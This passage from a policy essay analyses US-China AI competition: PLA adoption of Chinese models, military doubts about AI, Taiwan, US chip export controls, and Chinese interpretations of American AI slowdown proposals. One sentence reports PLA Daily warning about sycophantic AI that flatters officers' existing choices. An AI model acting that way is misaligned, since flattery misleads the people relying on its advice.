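Translation is a problem here, as it was with AGI. Probasco and colleagues point out that the Chinese word 目标 can mean a target to shoot at or just an object to detect, so some requests for "space target detection" may be for ordinary satellite tracking. But the original documents are no longer online, and the researchers don't cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check how the researchers interpreted them.

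### Accusations against named companies

American officials have gone further and accused particular AI companies of helping the PLA. In November 2026 two House committees reported that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen in cyberwarfare exercises. They said the military had also looked for servers to run these models for a command system, and had explored using models from Moonshot and MiniMax to write software on closed networks. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) adds that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August, though what they discussed is unknown.

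Military use of DeepSeek and Qwen is poor evidence that their developers cooperated with the military. Both models are open-weight, so their developers may never find out who is using them. American companies have a similar problem even with closed models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic in defence work, but that does not mean either company works for the PLA.

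The visits to Zhipu are more telling, because someone at the company had to agree to them. The visitors could have come to buy software, discuss a joint project or ask about security. Separately, a White House memo that leaked in November 2025 accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets, which Alibaba has denied.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports to other Chinese technology firms that it accused of working with the PLA, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Targets Chinese Firms Engaged in Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). The Pentagon makes a more careful claim about the AI industry in general, that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to put private companies' breakthroughs into military systems. That is surely right, but the PLA's ability to do this doesn't show how often it has done so.

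### Doubts inside the Chinese military

Chinese military writers are less confident about AI than their slogans suggest. Bresnick read 130 articles on military AI published in Chinese journals from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 discussed obstacles to using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of those, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. Most thought the United States was ahead.

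They worried that nobody could explain why an AI system had reached its conclusion, that an enemy could fool it, and that it might attack civilians or friendly troops. Many feared that unreliable systems could start or escalate a war. They also complained that China has little combat data for training AI, because it has not fought a war for more than four decades, and that some of what the military does record is still on paper.

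These writers may not have known about classified progress, and censorship limits what they can say. Their articles also predate the current models, but similar warnings have continued. On December 31, 2024, PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, insisted that AI should assist commanders and never replace them, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The South China Morning Post reported that by mid-2026 PLA Daily was warning about sycophantic AI, which tells officers what they want to hear and so confirms choices they have already made.

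An analysis in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, found that the number of PLA Daily articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. Over the same period, the number insisting on the human commander's final authority rose from 45 to 153. That number grew faster, but only from about 5% of the number mentioning AI or unmanned systems to about 6%.

China has political as well as safety reasons to insist on human command of military AI. The party has always demanded control of the army and would not want to share it with software. Sometimes China also uses the issue to criticise the United States. In March 2026 its defence ministry responded to reports about American use of AI by warning against letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions, according to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026).

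Fear of unreliable AI is weak evidence for the dovish view that China's aims are peaceful, because a general planning to invade Taiwan would also want reliable AI. The writers Bresnick cites still wanted China to build these systems, because they thought AI offered the PLA its best chance of winning a future war. Their fear is better evidence that the US and Chinese militaries share an interest in avoiding accidents, above all in nuclear command. Yuan (2026) examines the risks of using AI there, and the two countries' presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

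The PLA also has problems that better software won't fix. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, interviewed military personnel and officials from six places, including Taiwan, Japan and India, who had dealt with the PLA directly. They expect it to struggle in wartime with targets it had not planned for, which is what AI is supposed to help with. Each unit has a commander and a political commissar, which could slow decisions. Corruption has led to falsified training and maintenance records, and an AI system that learned from those records would give bad advice. Bresnick has separately argued for the need to "right-size the threat".

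### Would the same evidence count against the United States?

The US military does much the same. Its Maven Smart System uses AI to help officers make decisions, including about targets. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI to millions of its staff, starting with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) reports that the Pentagon soon announced it would add models from Elon Musk's company xAI and promised users "a decisive information advantage". The Pentagon also has a Defense Innovation Unit to bring in start-ups, which is also one aim of military-civil fusion. Israel and Ukraine use AI to support military decisions too.

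Almost any large military would buy AI in the 2020s, whether its government wanted conquest or safety, so the PLA's purchases should barely change anyone's view of China's aims. If an American can cite Qwen on a Chinese military server as proof that China seeks dominance, a Chinese analyst can cite Gemini at the Pentagon as proof that the United States does.

American companies can refuse military work more easily than Chinese ones, and journalists and courts can examine what the Pentagon does. These differences in accountability are good reasons to trust the American government's use of AI more than the Chinese government's, but they don't show what either government wants from its rival.

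Military purchases would reveal more about China's aims if the PLA took over the chips that DeepSeek and Alibaba need to train their next models, because Beijing would then be giving up commercial growth for military power. The published records show nothing on that scale.

### Taiwan

The PLA's plans for using AI reveal more about China's aims than the fact that it buys AI, and much of the planning concerns Taiwan. The Pentagon believes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over the island by the end of 2027. This is a judgement about capability and does not mean that Beijing has chosen a date to attack. But the PLA has also become more active near Taiwan, which detected 972 Chinese military aircraft in its air defence identification zone in 2021 and about 2,771 in 2024.

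Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it describes its preparations to take the island and keep the US Navy away as defending its sovereignty. Taiwan governs itself, and the same preparations look like plans for aggression to its government and to Washington. Several of the systems that Probasco and colleagues found in the PLA's requests fit both descriptions.

| What the PLA asked for | How Beijing could describe it | How Taipei or Washington could see it |
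|---|---|---|
| AI that recognises submarines from sonar | Finding foreign submarines near China's coast | Protecting an invasion fleet from them |
| Software that tracks ships with many sensors | Warning of an approaching navy | Enforcing a blockade, or aiming missiles at ships sent to break it |
| Algorithms that follow satellites' orbits | Protecting China's own satellites | Preparing to blind American forces |
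| Tools that make and detect deepfakes | Exposing foreign propaganda | Persuading Taiwan's people that resistance is hopeless |

China's official strategy of "active defence" doesn't settle what its aims are, because it allows China to attack first within a campaign that Beijing considers defensive. American plans are open to the same suspicion. Jones and colleagues want the United States to build large numbers of cheap underwater drones that can lay mines and strike targets, and to attack the PLA's networks in wartime to sow discord among its commanders. An American would call this deterrence, but a Chinese officer could reasonably see it as preparation to defeat China close to its own shores. The Pentagon says it does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China", but Beijing has no more reason to believe that than Washington has to believe China's strategy is defensive.

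This partly resembles a security dilemma, but the dispute goes beyond misunderstanding, because Beijing wants to bring Taiwan under its control and Taiwan's government opposes that. The Pentagon thinks Beijing has moved from deterring formal independence to pressing for unification. It notes that Chinese leaders omitted the phrase "peaceful unification" from several important statements in 2024 and 2025, but also that China's Taiwan office later reaffirmed it as basic policy.

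China's pressure on Taiwan is weak evidence of a plan for worldwide dominance. The Pentagon says China's military currently focuses on the chain of islands from Japan to the Malay Peninsula. It calls it "logical" that Chinese power will spread further as the country grows richer, but this forecast is based largely on capability. Jones and colleagues find that the PLA currently has few overseas bases and limited ability to move and supply forces far from home. The case for wider ambitions would be stronger if the PLA shifted its AI purchases from tools for finding ships in nearby waters to tools for supplying fleets in distant oceans. Requests for software to schedule landings on Taiwan's beaches, or to run its cities afterwards, would instead be evidence of a plan to invade and would be very hard to describe as defensive.

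## Do American chip controls restrain China or provoke it?

American chip controls are the closest thing this debate has to an experiment, because Washington has tightened and loosened them several times since 2022, and hawks and doves expected different results. People arguing about those results often don't separate whether the controls slow China down from whether they change what China wants. The controls could delay Chinese laboratories by a year and also make Beijing more determined to catch up.

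### Four years of changing rules

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their most powerful AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called this a landmark in relations between the two countries. The administration also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips. Its official reasons were mainly military. But three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that America needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, which is a much broader aim than keeping them from China's military.

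The first rule covered only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips and kept selling them. The Commerce Department decided that these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a think-tank report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains that in October 2023 the department stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to restrict. In comments published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre described the goal as cutting China off from leading-edge chips without unduly constraining American businesses. In December 2024 the department blacklisted another 140 companies and organisations, some of them outside China, to stop them from passing chips on, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s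 Updated Export Controls*.

By then Nvidia had designed the H20, a chip weak enough to be legal under the 2023 rule. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 and decided to allow it again in July, later asking for 15% of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's rated processing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objected that this gave China high-end chips it would not otherwise have had.

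| Date | American decision | Effect on the controls |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on the best AI chips and limits on chip-making machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to chips with slower connections | Tighter |
| December 2024 | 140 more names on the blacklist | Tighter |
| April 2025 | H20 sales blocked | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed to approved customers | Looser |
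| November 2026 | Licences for large data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Sullivan wanted to keep Chinese companies away from the best American chips, while Lutnick wanted them to depend on slightly worse ones. The controls could therefore fail by one official's standard and succeed by the other's.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology called this "a path of least resistance". *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described one attempt in early November, when such rentals were still legal. The House had already passed a bill in January to give the Commerce Department clearer authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act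 Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

The department acted without waiting for that bill. Under its rule of November 19, 2026, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. That is enough for modest research but far short of the roughly 50,000 newer chips that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng wanted for one very large model.

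The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that share work over a network. A Chinese company might still rent small amounts from many unconnected sites, but this would be more useful for serving customers than for training models, since training a large model usually requires thousands of chips working together. The department now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

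The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions (BIS (2026)). It also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Treasury was therefore tightening the controls while its secretary, Scott Bessent, was negotiating with Beijing. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

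### What Congress is considering

On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, with three measures on chips in it. The House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the three measures:

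- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules.

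With White House support, Nvidia had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure in 2025. Lawmakers were less receptive this time because they were questioning Jensen Huang about whether Nvidia had knowingly helped its chips reach China. Prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore customer, was involved in smuggling, which the company denies, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

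Beijing had denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It has particular reason to dislike the tracking proposal, which is meant to catch smugglers but would make even legal American chips look like a security risk to Beijing. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features and back doors in the H20, and Nvidia denied building any.

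### Have the controls slowed China?

Hawks expected the controls to slow Chinese AI, and there were early signs that they did. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* cites a Chinese company that told investors its operations had stalled because it couldn't get "bottleneck equipment". But it also describes how iFlytek, a speech-technology company, rented time on Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. In 2023 Huawei put a 7-nanometre processor in a phone, although the American rules were meant to hold Chinese chipmakers at the less advanced 14 to 16 nanometres. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats this as part of a pattern of Washington underestimating China's ability to work around technical limits.

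The best evidence that compute still matters comes from Chinese executives. Liang said in 2024 that money had "never been the problem" for DeepSeek and that the chip bans were. In late November 2026, people familiar with Moonshot's plans said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost overseas compute completely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moving from a release every six months to one every year would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six. Its customers would therefore be using models about three months further behind, even if each new model was as close to the American ones at launch as before. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the total gap between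 Chinese and American models could reach nine months.

These are forecasts by people whose companies would like the rule lifted. There is also some market evidence. Asian data centres have started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip has fallen 7% since the end of October. Data-centre owners, at least, seem to believe the rule will keep Chinese customers away.

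It is harder to say how much of China's lag the controls explain. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimated in April 2026 that America had about ten times as much compute, thanks to Nvidia's dominance and the controls, and that this gave it a lead of about seven months. But American companies also invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025, by the estimate that BOFIT cites, so spending alone could explain the whole gap in compute. However, some Chinese companies spend less because they can't buy the chips they want, which makes the shortages of money and chips difficult to separate. Liang complained in 2026 that he was short of both money and chips.

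Seven months is also a smaller lead than a tenfold advantage in compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, a rate at which tenfold growth takes about a year and a half. Chinese laboratories probably made up much of the difference with efficient algorithms, distillation and rented chips. American officials and companies are now trying to block the last two.

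Even a short delay can make the controls worthwhile to hawks. Transformer argues that a few months would let Americans repair weaknesses in their software before comparable hacking abilities spread to everyone through Chinese open-weight models. This argument holds even if Beijing has no hostile plans, but it depends on American companies and agencies using the time well.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

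Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China illegally. In a 2025 CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to an estimate cited by ChinaTalk's Skeptic, China added more than a million AI chips that year, so the middle figure is less than 14% of the total. Smuggled chips probably made up a larger share of the new computing power than of the chips, since smugglers have little reason to take legal risks for weak ones.

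Tighter rules seem to have encouraged smuggling. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips entered China in the three months after Washington blocked the H20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but in December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

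Doves expected the controls to speed up China's own chip production, and output has grown, though from a low base. An American export-control official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. These figures overstate what China could make without foreign parts in 2025. CSIS reported that Huawei had used intermediaries to get more than two million chip components from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, in breach of American rules.

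China also depends on foreign companies for many of the machines in its chip factories. A House committee found in 2026 that China was still the world's largest market for chip-making equipment. ASML expects to earn about 20% of its revenue there this year. If China makes its substitutes for American chips on imported machines, Washington has been restricting the chips while its allies sell China the means to replace them. The MATCH Act is supposed to close that gap.

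### Which came first?

Hawks are right that Beijing wanted to stop relying on foreign chips long before 2022. China set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014. In 2015 its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for the country to supply 70% of its own core components and basic materials within ten years. American controls can't have caused either decision.

The controls could still have made the effort faster or more serious. The fund's second round, in 2019, raised about 204 billion yuan, and the third, in May 2024, raised 344 billion, slightly more than the first two together. A dove can point out that the second round followed American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, and that the third followed the chip controls. A hawk can answer that a government committed to self-reliance would have kept raising more money anyway, and the three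 totals are consistent with either explanation.

Company behaviour is better evidence for the doves. Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy inferior Chinese chips while they could buy Nvidia's, whatever officials wanted. Now the largest of them are shifting towards domestic chips, and Huawei has gained customers that Beijing's plans alone had not brought it. Rhodium Group foresaw this danger in 2023 in *All In*, which called the tightened rules a bet that time was on America's side, even as China tried to replace American technology faster.

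### Why did Beijing turn chips down?

The two relaxations in 2025 should have helped show whether China's push for self-reliance was mainly a response to pressure or an old ambition, because a response to pressure should have eased when Washington allowed sales again.

After Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, and in September 2025 they told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing then limited imports of the H200. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s in China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in its latest quarter.

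Hawks take the refusals as proof that Beijing wanted independence all along. Doves reply that Washington had just blocked the H20 and then allowed it within three months, so no sensible government would build an industry around it. Lutnick's remark about addiction gave Beijing another reason to refuse. Both explanations are plausible. China would probably have turned the chips down under either one, so the episode should change few minds about its long-term aims. China's response would be a fairer test if Congress wrote a relaxation into law and it lasted for years, but nobody in Washington is proposing that.

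The episode shows that Beijing and its companies want different things. Officials accepted a worse supply of chips for the sake of independence, while Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips as far away as Europe. Part of China's shortage is therefore Beijing's own choice, and analysts who attribute all of it to American controls exaggerate the controls' effect.

### Did Beijing retaliate?

Doves were right to expect retaliation. After the December 2024 controls, Beijing quickly restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. That was a response to Trump's tariffs, though, so it is weak evidence of how China reacts to chip controls.

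Events that autumn more closely matched what doves had predicted. On September 29, 2025, the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later, Beijing announced much broader rare-earth controls, which covered some goods made outside China, with extra scrutiny for advanced chips and military AI. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi met on October 30, and each government then suspended its new measure for a year.

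This episode looks like the spiral model, since each side answered the other's latest restriction, although the spiral stopped within a month. The deterrence model also fits, with China as the deterrer, because Beijing responded firmly to an American move and Washington backed off. Hawks conclude that America must reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals, while doves conclude that it should stop adding restrictions. The episode supports both recommendations, since rare earths will remain a threat as long as China dominates the supply.

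The prediction that the controls would reduce cooperation has held up less well. The two governments held their first AI talks in 2024, a year and a half after the original controls, and agreed to further dialogue in 2026. On the day the remote-access rule took effect, Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two governments might have agreed on more without the controls, but that is impossible to check. Their trade truce lasts until January 10, 2027, so Beijing may be delaying its response.

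### Why the experiment is a poor one

The effect of the chip controls is hard to isolate because no one can observe what China would have done without them. Analysts can compare China before and after the broad controls began in October 2022, but ChatGPT came out the following month and raised companies' demand for AI chips. Comparing Chinese companies with American ones doesn't help much either, because the American companies had far more money.

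Enforcement was also weak, and American policy kept changing. If China kept up despite the controls, that might mean that controls don't work or that Washington never fully applied them. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts", which makes it hard to attribute any result to a particular rule. A Chinese company planning a data centre in 2025 had to guess what would be legal by the time it opened.

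Private American companies have made the effect of chip controls harder to judge by improving their defences against distillation. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release date for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the project blamed this partly on those defences. The new chip rule could delay the model into 2027. If it does, both the companies' defences and government policy will have contributed to the delay. Zhipu has also released a model that it says performs as well as ones about three or four times its size, so a shortage of chips may also be pushing it to use them more efficiently.

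### Slowing China and changing its aims

The two questions can have different answers, and each combination has a different lesson for policy.

| | Beijing's aims stay the same | Beijing becomes more determined |
|---|---|---|
| **The controls slow China a lot** | The hawks' best case | America gains time now and faces a more independent rival later |
| **The controls hardly slow China** | American companies lose sales for little benefit | The doves' worst case |

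The evidence best fits the top right of this table, though the delay is smaller than many hawks hoped. Chinese laboratories say they lack compute and behave as though they do. Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, but it now has more willing customers for domestic chips and a stronger reason to build the industry quickly.

A country can want independence from American chips without wanting to dominate the world with AI. Doves who say the controls could push China into a race to AGI need evidence that China wants dominance, but after four years of controls it has no visible national AGI project. This is only weak evidence against their fear, because China might be short of chips and waiting until it can make better ones.

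The case for the controls depends largely on how soon AI becomes decisive. Someone who expects this within two or three years can accept a more self-sufficient China in the 2030s in exchange for keeping it behind now. If the contest is expected to last decades, using up American leverage should be a bigger worry, because the controls will matter less as Chinese chips improve.

The next few months should provide better evidence than the past four years. Foreign data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until about February 17, 2027, to get licences, so Moonshot and Zhipu may soon lose much of the compute they rent. Congress is also pushing for restrictions in large part because of the accusations against Nvidia, not because of a sudden change in China's AI programme, which makes it easier to tell what the new restrictions cause. If Chinese releases slow down while Beijing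 keeps spreading AI through the economy, the controls will have restrained China without provoking a race. If Beijing instead gathers its best chips into one or two laboratories soon afterwards, the doves' warning will look much stronger.

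## How do Chinese officials and analysts read American intentions?

On November 17, 2026, the day after Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips, two Chinese ministries condemned it in very similar words. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way".

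In the containment reading, Washington uses security as a pretext for holding back China's development. Xi Jinping said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China.

Chinese officials make the accusation but also offer to talk. At the September summit Xi told Trump that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A few days later Guo called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing may think American policy can still change, or it may want talks to gain time, and the official statements are consistent with both explanations.

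### The American acts behind the complaint

Cai Cuihong, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, gives a more careful version of the official argument in Guancha.cn's August 2026 interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*. She thinks the last three American administrations all saw China as their most important strategic competitor in AI but tried to control different things.

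| Administration | What it tried to control | Cai's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | Which Chinese companies could get American technology | The blacklisting of Huawei, tighter investment screening |
| Biden | China's ability to build advanced AI at all | The 2022 chip controls, and limits on memory chips and software tools in 2024 |
| Trump, second term | Whose AI the rest of the world uses | Exports of American chips, models and standards, and a possible ban on Chinese models |

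The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Cai objects that the number of controlled technologies kept growing. This fairly challenges the claim that the controls were narrow, but it doesn't show that security was a pretext. During the same years, AI became much more useful for hacking and weapons, so a government that cared only about security might have widened its controls too.

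Cai expects American pressure to raise costs first and lead to Chinese substitutes later. She doesn't claim that the pressure will make China stronger, and warns that wasteful duplication could make the technology gap permanent. She also notes how Americans use China in their own disputes. In Utah, people linked local opponents of a data centre to China, and later conceded that there was no evidence of a link.

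Chinese analysts also cite the dispute over distillation. Researchers at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director, point to a Senate hearing titled "Stealth Stealing" and to a cable, first reported by Reuters, in which the State Department told American diplomats to publicise the alleged theft worldwide.

### Is a joint slowdown a trap?

A September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei tested Chinese suspicions of American intentions by calling for both slower AI development and tighter controls on China. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

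Li Yuhua went much further in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"* (2026) ("Behind America's hidden battle over slowing AI, another Hongmen banquet for China"). At the original Hongmen banquet, in 206 BC, the host's adviser planned to have the guest of honour killed. Li thinks the trap would work roughly like this:

1. American companies agree to slow down together, using model tests, monitoring of compute and outside verification.
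2. Their existing standards become the template for international rules.
3. Washington invites China to join.
4. If China accepts, the rules limit its ability to catch up. If it refuses, Washington accuses it of rejecting responsibility for global safety.

Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same proposal. Li reports that Trump dismissed the calls to slow down and said China would benefit most. The two claims can both be true, because China would catch up if only American companies slowed, but would remain behind if both countries slowed equally while the chip controls stayed in place.

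Li has identified a real problem with Amodei's proposal, and Salib, an American, also expects China to refuse permanent second place. But Li says little about whether AI might escape human control. If that danger is serious, China could be better off accepting second place for a while than joining a race that nobody survives. An analyst who thinks the danger is invented will see only the disadvantages of accepting second place.

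Other Chinese commentators treat both sides of the American debate over slowing AI development as trying to contain China, which makes the containment reading almost impossible to disprove. For Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the nationalist state newspaper Global Times interviewed experts about the dispute between Amodei and American politicians who rejected any moratorium. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said the politicians wanted to uphold American hegemony and the companies wanted to stop China from narrowing the gap.

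Ma made one claim that events could refute. "No company will actually slow down," he said, because each wants the others to stop while it keeps running. He would be wrong about this if American companies gave up valuable training time without any Chinese concession.

### Sincerity, salesmanship or dominance

Many Chinese analysts explain American warnings about AGI by who would profit from them. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) examines Anthropic's June call for a possible pause. Three days before the call, the company had filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. The paper points out that evidence of dangerous progress also advertises Anthropic's technology to investors.

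Chinese analysts have better evidence than the timing for doubting Anthropic's motives. Anthropic expressed only a vague willingness to join a pause, and it released new models within a week. It refuses to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Financial Times reported that it had sent engineers to help the National Security Agency use a model and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese reader can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's idea of safety protects Americans better than anyone else. The Fudan paper also takes the technical obstacles to a pause seriously, especially the difficulty of checking whether a rival laboratory has stopped.

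Amodei's essay appeared in September, a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion from the share sale. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, said in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the company could now present weak revenue growth as "responsible leadership". The day the essay appeared, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, partly because of its safety work. Li interprets this as a way to avoid investors' questions about OpenAI's losses. Chinese critics have therefore seen a commercial motive in both a planned share sale and a postponed one. Each explanation could be right, but together they show how easily critics can find a motive for any decision.

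Zhu Youping of the State Information Center, a government research body, said in the interview *美巨头喊AI"降速"，安全之外还在盘算什么* (2026) ("American giants call for AI to slow down: what are they calculating besides safety?") that the companies' calls mix "real anxiety about safety" with obvious commercial calculation. AI agents can use tools and make plans, so the same settings may produce different actions in different situations, and accidents could become common as companies deploy more agents. But expensive tests and audits would burden small companies far more than large ones. This reading is more convincing than one that sees only safety concerns or only commercial motives, because a company can believe its own warnings and still prefer the rules that suit it.

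State media have been less patient. In August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social-media account run by the state broadcaster, asked how a company convinced it was saving humanity had become a byword for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

Some scholars take American talk of AGI at face value. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argues that the United States follows a "model-centric path" with AGI as its ultimate goal, while China spreads AI through its economy and treats general capabilities as infrastructure. The argument appears in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

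Lu dates American preparations for AGI to a 2016 Obama White House report, although that report predicted that general AI was at least decades away. Lu also writes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI, but the five-year plan had promised three months earlier to explore paths to "general artificial intelligence". The Jamestown Foundation made a similar mistake about China by reading AGI into nearly every Chinese plan since 2017. Analysts in both countries seem more willing to find AGI in the rival's older documents than in their own government's recent ones.

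### The case for cooperating on safety

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, is the best-known Chinese advocate of working with the United States on AI safety. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao 2026), she wrote that the two countries might struggle to become partners in AI but had a shared duty not to create systemic risks together.

Her main argument is that the countries that trust each other least have the most need for a way to explain AI malfunctions to each other. If an AI system attacked a power grid because of a fault, the victim might have little time to work out whether the attack was deliberate, and distrust would make it more likely to assume so. A suspicious Chinese reader can accept this argument more easily because it doesn't depend on good American intentions.

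Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September 2026, described hostile acts by both countries. American officials had floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies and restricted imports of humanoid robots. A Chinese vulnerability database had reported a back door in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba had banned its staff from using it. She also criticised Beijing for having no clear public agenda for the AI dialogue, which let Washington define most of it.

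Xiao proposed that talks start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, then move to methods for testing models and reporting accidents. She asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington announced its remote-access rule in November, when the two governments had planned to hold their next exchange on AI. The announcement weakened the position of anyone in Beijing who had argued that talks would bring restraint.

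Others share her aim. Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, wants to extend the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, and suggests that China and the United States should see themselves as "co-risk bearers". Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. She also belongs to a Chinese network of AI safety institutions set up to represent the country abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the network's claim to government support credible but its exact relationship with the government unclear.

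Cai's view falls somewhere between Li's and Xiao's. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the three conditions she set for cooperation in May: it must be reciprocal, stick to high-risk problems, and include developing countries. China would not accept "being folded passively" into tests and rules that the United States had defined alone.

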